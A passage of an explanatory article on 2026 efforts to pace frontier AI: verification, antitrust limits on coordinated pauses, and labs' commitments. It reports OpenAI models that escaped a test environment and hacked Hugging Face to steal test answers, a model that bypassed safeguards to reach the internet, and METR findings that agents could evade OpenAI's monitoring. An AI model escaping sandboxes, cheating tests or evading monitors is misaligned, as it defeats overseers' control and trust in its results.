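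Wagman wants the two sides to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or halt in certain kinds of development, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, an unusual rise in chip use, or methods that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing. Because perfect verification is impossible, she aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement is the rational choice. In other words, *pL* must exceed 1.

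Her plan has an advantage over Anthropic's because it gives each country a limited obligation and a reason to keep it. But several of her warning signs are visible only inside a laboratory, so *p* would be low unless each country admitted the other's inspectors or found a substitute. Even then, the two sides could disagree about whether a sign had appeared.

Finding a large enough *L* may be harder still. No outside body has the power over the United States or China that the Financial Action Task Force has over most countries. The two countries can hurt each other, though. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the United States controls most of the best chips. But an American threat to cut off chips is weak because the United States has already cut off the most advanced ones. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s,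 the best chips they can buy with a licence, as they try to develop their own.

Washington could instead offer to relax its controls in exchange for inspections, and withdraw the offer if China cheated, which would also be a penalty. According to Anthropic, executives at Chinese labs cite a shortage of chips as their main constraint, so they might greatly value access to better chips than the H200. Relaxing the controls would reverse the policy that Anthropic recommends, and it would strengthen China if the agreement later collapsed. But it may be one of the few things the United States could offer that China wants enough to reconsider its position.

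### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, limit what an agreement between two governments can cover. The researchers at Fudan University point out that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and volunteer groups work on AI, and conclude that no global pause could cover them all. Axios reports that American labs and officials fear Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap with the frontier.

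Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a developer's promise to behave responsibly does not bind those users. If such a model were good enough to do AI research, groups that had not joined the agreement could use it to look for better methods while the large companies paused. The longer the pause lasted, the more these groups could reduce the large companies' lead.

Most smaller developers cannot train a frontier model, which still takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. A volunteer group is therefore a much smaller threat to an agreement than a company like DeepSeek or Alibaba, which a government can regulate. Many smaller developers also depend on large companies to release the models they adapt. If the United States and China stopped their own companies from publishing the weights of new frontier models, these developers would lose most of that supply. Anthropic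 observes that Chinese labs already seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, which would make such a rule easier to accept.

Downloadable models are therefore a stronger objection to a pause lasting decades than to one lasting a year or two. They are also a reason to act early, because a rule against publishing weights can't withdraw models that have already been released.

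## Whether competition law allows an agreement to pause

American competition (antitrust) law might forbid rival developers from agreeing to pause, even if they all wanted to. The law assumes that customers benefit when companies compete, and a pause is an agreement not to compete. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examined Anthropic's proposal later in June 2026. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) concluded that Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against joining such an agreement, even if developers could verify that the others had paused.

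### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, it would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se* (in themselves) and refuse to hear any justification.

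The choice between these approaches could decide a case about a pause. Under the rule of reason, the developers could at least present evidence of why they had paused. If the court treated the pause as illegal *per se*, the other side would mainly have to prove that the agreement existed.

Felstead thinks a pause risks the harsher treatment because it looks like an output restriction, an agreement between competitors to limit what they make, develop or offer. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception in that case and weighed the effects of a limit on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can sell any games. It still ruled against the NCAA, the association that had imposed the limit. AI developers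 would find this exception hard to use, since each can build and sell a model without the others' help.

### Three designs for a pause

Felstead applies these rules to Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause. He finds that the more firmly the developers commit themselves, the greater the legal risk.

If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the antitrust risk is small because Section 1 covers only agreements. But Felstead agrees with Anthropic that a pause by one lab alone would achieve little.

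In a second design, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and decides when work must stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend because the labs promise nothing to each other directly. But one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work, so the contracts together would have much the same effect as a pact between the labs.

In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy manufacturers one at a time to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. The manufacturers would go along only if their competitors did, and the court upheld a finding that they had in effect agreed with one another. Anthropic's June offer is similarly conditional, since the company expects to pause if other developers verifiably do so. That condition makes strategic sense, but it would make it harder for Anthropic to argue later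 that it had paused independently.

A formal agreement among the labs to pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead thinks a court could condemn it *per se* as a plain restriction on output.

He points out, however, that developers will not trust a pause without firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification and some consequence for anyone who breaks it. Each of these would help to prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be safer legally, but no developer could rely on it while a rival had so much to gain by cheating.

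Verification may also create a legal risk. Felstead wrote in Lawfare in March that safety work which gives labs access to each other's unreleased models and private research may face greater antitrust uncertainty than looser cooperation. An article in ProMarket warns that even an alliance in which large technology companies share sensitive information to protect vital internet systems risks violating Section 1. Anthropic wants developers to be able to check on one another, and someone who inspects a competitor's data centre could learn a lot about its next product. An independent inspector who reported only whether a lab had stopped would reduce this risk, though the agreement to stop would still pose a legal risk.

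### Whether safety is a defence

If a court did apply the rule of reason, the developers would presumably argue that the pause made the public safer. The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* suggests that this argument might fail. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, which the society defended by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its own case.

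The main argument for a pause sounds much like the engineers'. Anthropic and its rivals believe that racing makes AI more dangerous and that they need to race less.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different. Its risks could be catastrophic and are spread widely, and most of the people who bear them have not bought anything from an AI company. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that depended on test results and had an outside monitor.

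Harm to outsiders only weakly distinguishes frontier AI from bridges, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court rejected the engineers' defence anyway. The scale of the possible harm and the lack of other protection are better distinctions. Building codes and licensing apply to a bridge however its engineer was chosen, while Congress has passed no safety law specific to frontier AI. A judge could accept all of this and still conclude that Congress, rather than a group of competitors, should fix the problem.

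Developers would have a better chance of defending their agreement if they could show that it improved their products. Courts applying the rule of reason can consider quality, and a shared safety test might make customers more willing to trust and buy AI models. That could justify an agreement not to release a model until it passed the test. A general halt would be much harder to justify this way, since customers would get no new models.

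### The lawsuit of September 2026

Felstead worried that the threat of litigation would deter labs even if they could win in court. In September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a class action in a federal court in California that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs relied on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They did not allege that the companies' safety concerns were fake.

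The events they describe took less than a week. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane confirmed OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs filed their case on 18 September.

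They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. A cautious company that asks whether a pause is legal can therefore strengthen the case against it.

An obvious weakness in the case is that several chief executives can favour a slower pace in public without having agreed on anything, and courts don't normally infer a conspiracy just because competitors behave alike. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but how useful depends on what the companies were working on, because designing a safety test together is very different from agreeing to delay a model.

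The plaintiffs also say they don't object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would limit competition. The labs can therefore ask the government to slow them all down with much less legal risk than agreeing among themselves to slow down.

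The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they can prove. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million people paid $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a six-month slowdown made the service worth 10% less to them. Their loss would be $120 million, and the damages $360 million. That is about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that believed a pause would prevent a catastrophe might accept the cost. An injunction would be a bigger obstacle, since a judge could end the pause by ordering the developers to stop coordinating.

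### Guidance from the federal agencies

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept. Anthropic had asked regulators for such guidance well before the June essay. The two agencies issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them.

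In February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The FTC asked the public which topics, technologies and business models the agencies should cover, and its examples included algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The agencies extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Felstead found requests for protection for safety work between AI labs in several of the submissions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still revising the guidelines, and no new version had come to light by early December.

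Felstead would like the new guidelines to set out when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason rather than condemn it outright. The labs could also ask the agencies about a specific plan. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed action, and the FTC gives advisory opinions.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about an AI slowdown. According to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which does not attribute individual answers, most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance. One panellist argued that guidance is easier than a statute to change or withdraw once it is out of date. The same person warned, citing the engineers' case, that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against other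 social benefits.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal avenues may be enough for much of the labs' safety work, and that they leave more room for collective work than the argument over a waiver suggests. These avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. His argument is encouraging for shared research and testing, which are easier to defend than a halt.

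Guidance tells companies what the federal agencies intend to do, but it has a serious limit because it does not bind private plaintiffs. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy either. In *Buist*, a favorable letter from the Justice Department might have influenced the judge, but it would not have prevented the four consumers from suing.

The agencies may not want to write a favorable letter. In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits to development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants regulation could sincerely want permission to coordinate until it arrives. Ferguson is also keen to replace the old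 guidelines and said their withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". Even so, developers would be unwise to rely on his agency's approval.

### An exemption from Congress

Congress could protect the labs from both private and federal lawsuits by exempting a pause from the Sherman Act. The proposals that have got furthest are much narrower. In July, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) backed a bill that would exempt AI labs when they share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators had also at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

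An exemption for sharing threat information would let one lab warn another about a dangerous capability, which would help with the notification step in a coordinated pause. It would not clearly let the labs agree to stop work in response.

By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", the familiar charge that the companies want to protect their lead. Critics of the administration's approach to AI also oppose an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington provides better leadership.

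The case against a broad exemption holds whatever the companies' motives. Frontier AI already has few serious competitors. If they could lawfully meet to agree on how fast to improve their models, they would learn a lot about each other's plans and could easily go on to agree on release dates and then prices. Customers would have little chance of telling whether a delay was for safety or merely for profit. One of the Chamber's experts pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Felstead, who wants to make a pause possible, also opposes a general exemption for AI labs and asks for a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

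These objections are much weaker against an exemption with strict limits. Congress could protect only pauses that followed a failed test by an outside evaluator, require a public official to approve each one, and end the protection after a few months unless the official renewed it. Competition law could still apply in full to any discussion of prices or customers. Most of the Chamber's experts would still object to asking Congress for a special rule, and one worried that technology would soon make it obsolete. But under guidance alone, private plaintiffs could still sue over a pause that both agencies had approved.

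An exemption from American competition law would also leave labs subject to other countries' laws. Anthropic wants labs in several countries to pause together, and developers worry about competition authorities abroad as well.

### A legal duty to stop

Felstead would prefer Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross specified capability thresholds. Each company would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with the others, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. One of the Chamber's experts similarly thought the government should regulate frontier AI in advance, because the major developers had already shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks.

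A legal duty would also bind developers that did not want to pause, whereas an exemption would only protect the willing ones.

Congress would have to choose the thresholds, which would be hard because companies and researchers can't yet agree on how to measure the capabilities that matter most. Felstead saw no sign in June that such a law was coming. In November Amodei published principles for frontier AI legislation, but these are only one company's proposal.

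Competition law is therefore a much greater obstacle to a pause that companies arrange among themselves than to one that governments impose. Congress could write Anthropic's condition into a statute requiring a pause, so that American developers would have to stop only once the president certified that China had placed the same duty on Chinese developers.

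## What the companies have bound themselves to do

Until a government requires a pause, the pace of frontier AI depends mostly on what its developers choose to do. Their leaders have published a great deal about slowing down since 4 June, but most of it is not binding. A chief executive can call for slower AI progress without changing what the company does, and a company that asks Congress for a law has to obey it only if it passes. A voluntary measure, such as delaying a training run, changes what a company does, but the company can end it at any time. An enforceable duty is harder to abandon because someone outside the company can punish a breach.

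### What they asked governments to do

Six days after the June essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for a law requiring independent tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order to go further and make testing mandatory.

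Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency, with developers publishing their safety procedures and reporting serious incidents. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too vague for anyone to write good rules against them, and that this had changed. But he wrote about blocking release and deployment, not training, so a company could still have built a dangerous model and, unless "deployment" included internal use, used it to help design the next one.

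In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by 29 July. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

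The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, and they promised nothing about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later. That is close to what Favaro and Clark asked for in June, but the staff addressed the US government directly and wrote about automated AI development, which is narrower than frontier AI as a whole. The IFP's recommendation that Washington use its talks with China to prepare verification measures builds on this letter.

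OpenAI made its own requests on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It called for mandatory national safety rules that would be based on what models can do and apply only to the few labs at the frontier. It also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had declined to support before the recent jump in capabilities. Two concern independent safety assessors and AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of companion chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic genes, so they have little to do with the pace of development.

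### The leaked bill and the November principles

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

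A court hearing protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the government cut off foreign access to its models in June. But the critics were right that the standard of proof is too high. Evidence that a catastrophe is imminent may come too late for a lawsuit to prevent it, and in June Amodei had called for a power to act on any "unacceptable" risk in the four areas.

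At the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. These principles address much of the criticism of the bill.

| | June plan | Bill leaked in October | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | A public agency, or private organisations it authorises | Evaluators without a licence | A public agency, or third parties it licenses |
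| What the government could block | Deployment | A model, with a court's agreement | Release, or training inside the company |
| Grounds for blocking | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Imminent catastrophic risk | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |

The power to stop training is the largest change. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, calls it close to a licence to train and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay, and the one that attracted the least attention. Amodei also wants companies to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it. His position on state laws reverses the emphasis of the leaked bill. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states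 could go further in most areas.

In September Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development. A regulator could limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, or it could block models that reached a dangerous level of capability without good enough safeguards. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. A limit on compute lacks this advantage, since it would slow careful and careless labs equally. However, it would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips, whereas a capability threshold depends on tests that models increasingly recognise.

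For the speed limit, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Parekh expects them to attempt comprehensive AI legislation, which President Trump would still have to sign.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI was the first of the two companies to interrupt its work. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra caution with any model whose abilities reach a level it calls Critical. On 7 August OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the resulting slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

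OpenAI gave details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it restored this access case by case. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested their safeguards on smaller runs.

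OpenAI paused one stage of training for two weeks and postponed one large run, but it kept training at a smaller scale. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, overstated this by calling it an indefinite training halt. Still, Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

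OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring of its training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company would be unlikely to use that much just for publicity, because few outsiders would notice if it used less.

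OpenAI had launched Astra as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, 24 days after the post. Such a short slowdown is consistent with OpenAI's stated purpose of taking time to improve its safeguards. But OpenAI decided what counted as Critical, whether Astra had reached that level and whether the new safeguards were adequate, and it was rewriting the framework at the same time. Nick Moës, who directs The Future Society, called this kind of self-policing the industry's structural weakness, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He also warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down alone, it risked being "replaced by Anthropic".

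Pachocki then wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". In his September article, Lehane turned this into a promise that OpenAI would "slow or stop" developing or deploying any system it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. He added that the company should not pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it could do so safely.

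Unlike Anthropic's June commitment, this promise depends on OpenAI's own judgement of what is unacceptable, not on what rivals do. OpenAI apparently acted on a similar judgement within weeks, when it delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed this in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November.

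In that essay Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They refer to perplexity, which is another way of expressing a model's loss. If the loss is *L*, the perplexity is *e*^*L*, and a perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations. A limit based on perplexity would be hard to fake but easy to get round, because perplexity, like loss, doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Parekh makes the narrower and fairer point that OpenAI named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

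### What Anthropic did without its rivals

A resignation at Anthropic in September preceded Amodei's call to pace the frontier, which he published on the 12th. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same continuous access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
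3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step, working with embedded evaluators, immediately and regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators' job is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for making promises about pace verifiable, and Anthropic has since begun the work. The heads of the leading AI companies later signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

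On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, were moving to alignment, security and safeguards, and that dozens had already moved.

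Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) pointed out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for everyone. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

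Researchers can keep using the old model during such a wait, so the effect on progress depends on how much faster research goes with the new one. If it goes *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
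| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A 14-day wait would therefore make little difference while each model is only slightly better at research than the last. It would matter more as AI gets closer to doing the research alone, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down. The design is sensible, but even then it would delay each model by at most two weeks.

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares, which had fallen below their offering price the week before, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost of a delay, but it does not support the idea that investors punish any show of caution.

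### How far Amodei has moved from the June essay

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause and expected Anthropic to join one if its rivals verifiably did. Amodei has since called a pause infeasible and undesirable, so his position on stopping altogether is weaker than theirs, though it is stronger in other respects.

The June offer depended on other developers, but by November Anthropic had delayed a generation of models by six weeks on its own, without any way to check that others were doing the same. The two positions are compatible if six weeks is too short a delay for Anthropic to lose its place. But the delay shows that the company can do more alone than the June essay implied.

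Amodei justifies acting alone with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to its competitors. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This is his own account, but the White House accord offers some independent support, because it took up the idea of embedded evaluators after Anthropic had adopted it. However, he admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

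Favaro and Clark left open who would enforce a pause and imagined labs in several countries stopping together. Amodei instead wants an agency that could stop an American training run under American law, and he treats agreement with China as a separate and harder step. That makes his plan easier to start, but Congress could adopt all five principles without bringing the pause described in June any closer, since no Chinese developer would have to stop.

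### Who could tell if a promise were broken

| Commitment | Kind | Who could tell if the company broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic expects to slow or pause if others verifiably do (June) | Statement of intent | Nobody, until a way of verifying a pause exists |
| AI staff want tools for pacing development (July) | Request to government | Nobody, since the signatories promised nothing |
| OpenAI will monitor training and tests that involve tools (August) | Voluntary measure | Its staff, and outside testers if it admits them |
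| OpenAI will slow or stop unsafe systems (September) | Voluntary promise | Mainly its staff, because OpenAI decides what is unsafe |
| Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators (September) | Voluntary measure | The evaluators |
| Anthropic will wait 14 days and delay pretraining (November) | Voluntary measure | Its staff, and evaluators with enough access |
| Anthropic will pause general releases (November) | Voluntary measure | Anyone |
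| Large developers must follow their published safety frameworks | Enforceable duty in California | The state, with help from whistleblowers |

Outside access can reveal what a company's own account leaves out. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of its best models. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the monitoring system. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began, and that an agent could have avoided monitoring in several ways.

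But evaluators can tell the public only what they are free to publish. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace of research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator in the same position could learn that Anthropic had ended the 14-day wait early and still be unable to publish its evidence. A commitment to let evaluators report any broken promise without the company's approval would make the other commitments much more credible.

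The enforceable duty in the last row comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law that both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That penalty is small for Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A company can also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change.

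The companies' own policies carry more legal weight than their leaders' essays. If Anthropic wrote the waiting period into its published framework, California could penalise it for using a new model too early. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the November measures over time, and adding them to the framework would be an easy way to begin.

The most forceful slowdowns of the year came from the US government, which didn't rely on any of these promises and used a power no lab had asked for. It used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline for several weeks in June. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, Nolan reported, after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Nolan notes that the government did this with few rules and little transparency.

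### Whether anyone has slowed

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that fellow chief executives Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call. Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff before Amodei published the call, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Days later he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

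The main releases since June look different beside these statements.

| 2026 | Pledges and measures | New models |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's essay (4 June) and testing plan (10 June) | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) |
| July | Staff letter (28 July) | GPT-5.6 Sol, available by late July |
| August to September | OpenAI's training pause and policy pledges; Amodei's three steps | GPT-6 Astra, by 11 September |
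| October | Anthropic works with METR's evaluators | Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users (28 October) |
| November | Anthropic's delays; OpenAI's proposed limits (both 30 November) | GPT-6 Cyber (5 November); Gemini 4 Neon (18 November); GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

Google DeepMind released models faster than before. Gemini 4 Neon was its fourth in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin reported that on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delays, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap to self-improvement. Musk predicted on 10 November that his next model, Grok 5, would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months. No pause in training at Google DeepMind or Musk's company was publicly known by early December, so their leaders'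 support for pacing has not visibly changed what the companies do.

Altman and Amodei have better records, since both their companies interrupted work that would have made their models stronger. Neither interruption was purely a sacrifice. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, Siddiqui reported, so pausing some training may have been less painful than usual. Anthropic paused general releases only after it put out Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest models on the market, so it could wait for a while without losing much.

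Release dates are also a poor measure of a recent slowdown, because a model released in November reflects training decisions made months earlier. The pretraining that Anthropic postponed would have produced a model some time in 2027. The time horizons that METR measures were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November, so progress had not slowed by then, but that figure can't be used to predict the effect of the latest delays.

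The companies' commitments would probably slow progress only slightly. If Anthropic stopped all its progress for six weeks every year, which is much more than it has promised, its average pace would fall by about 12%. METR estimates that the company is improving its models at roughly twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, so it would still be improving them about 1.8 times as fast as it did then.
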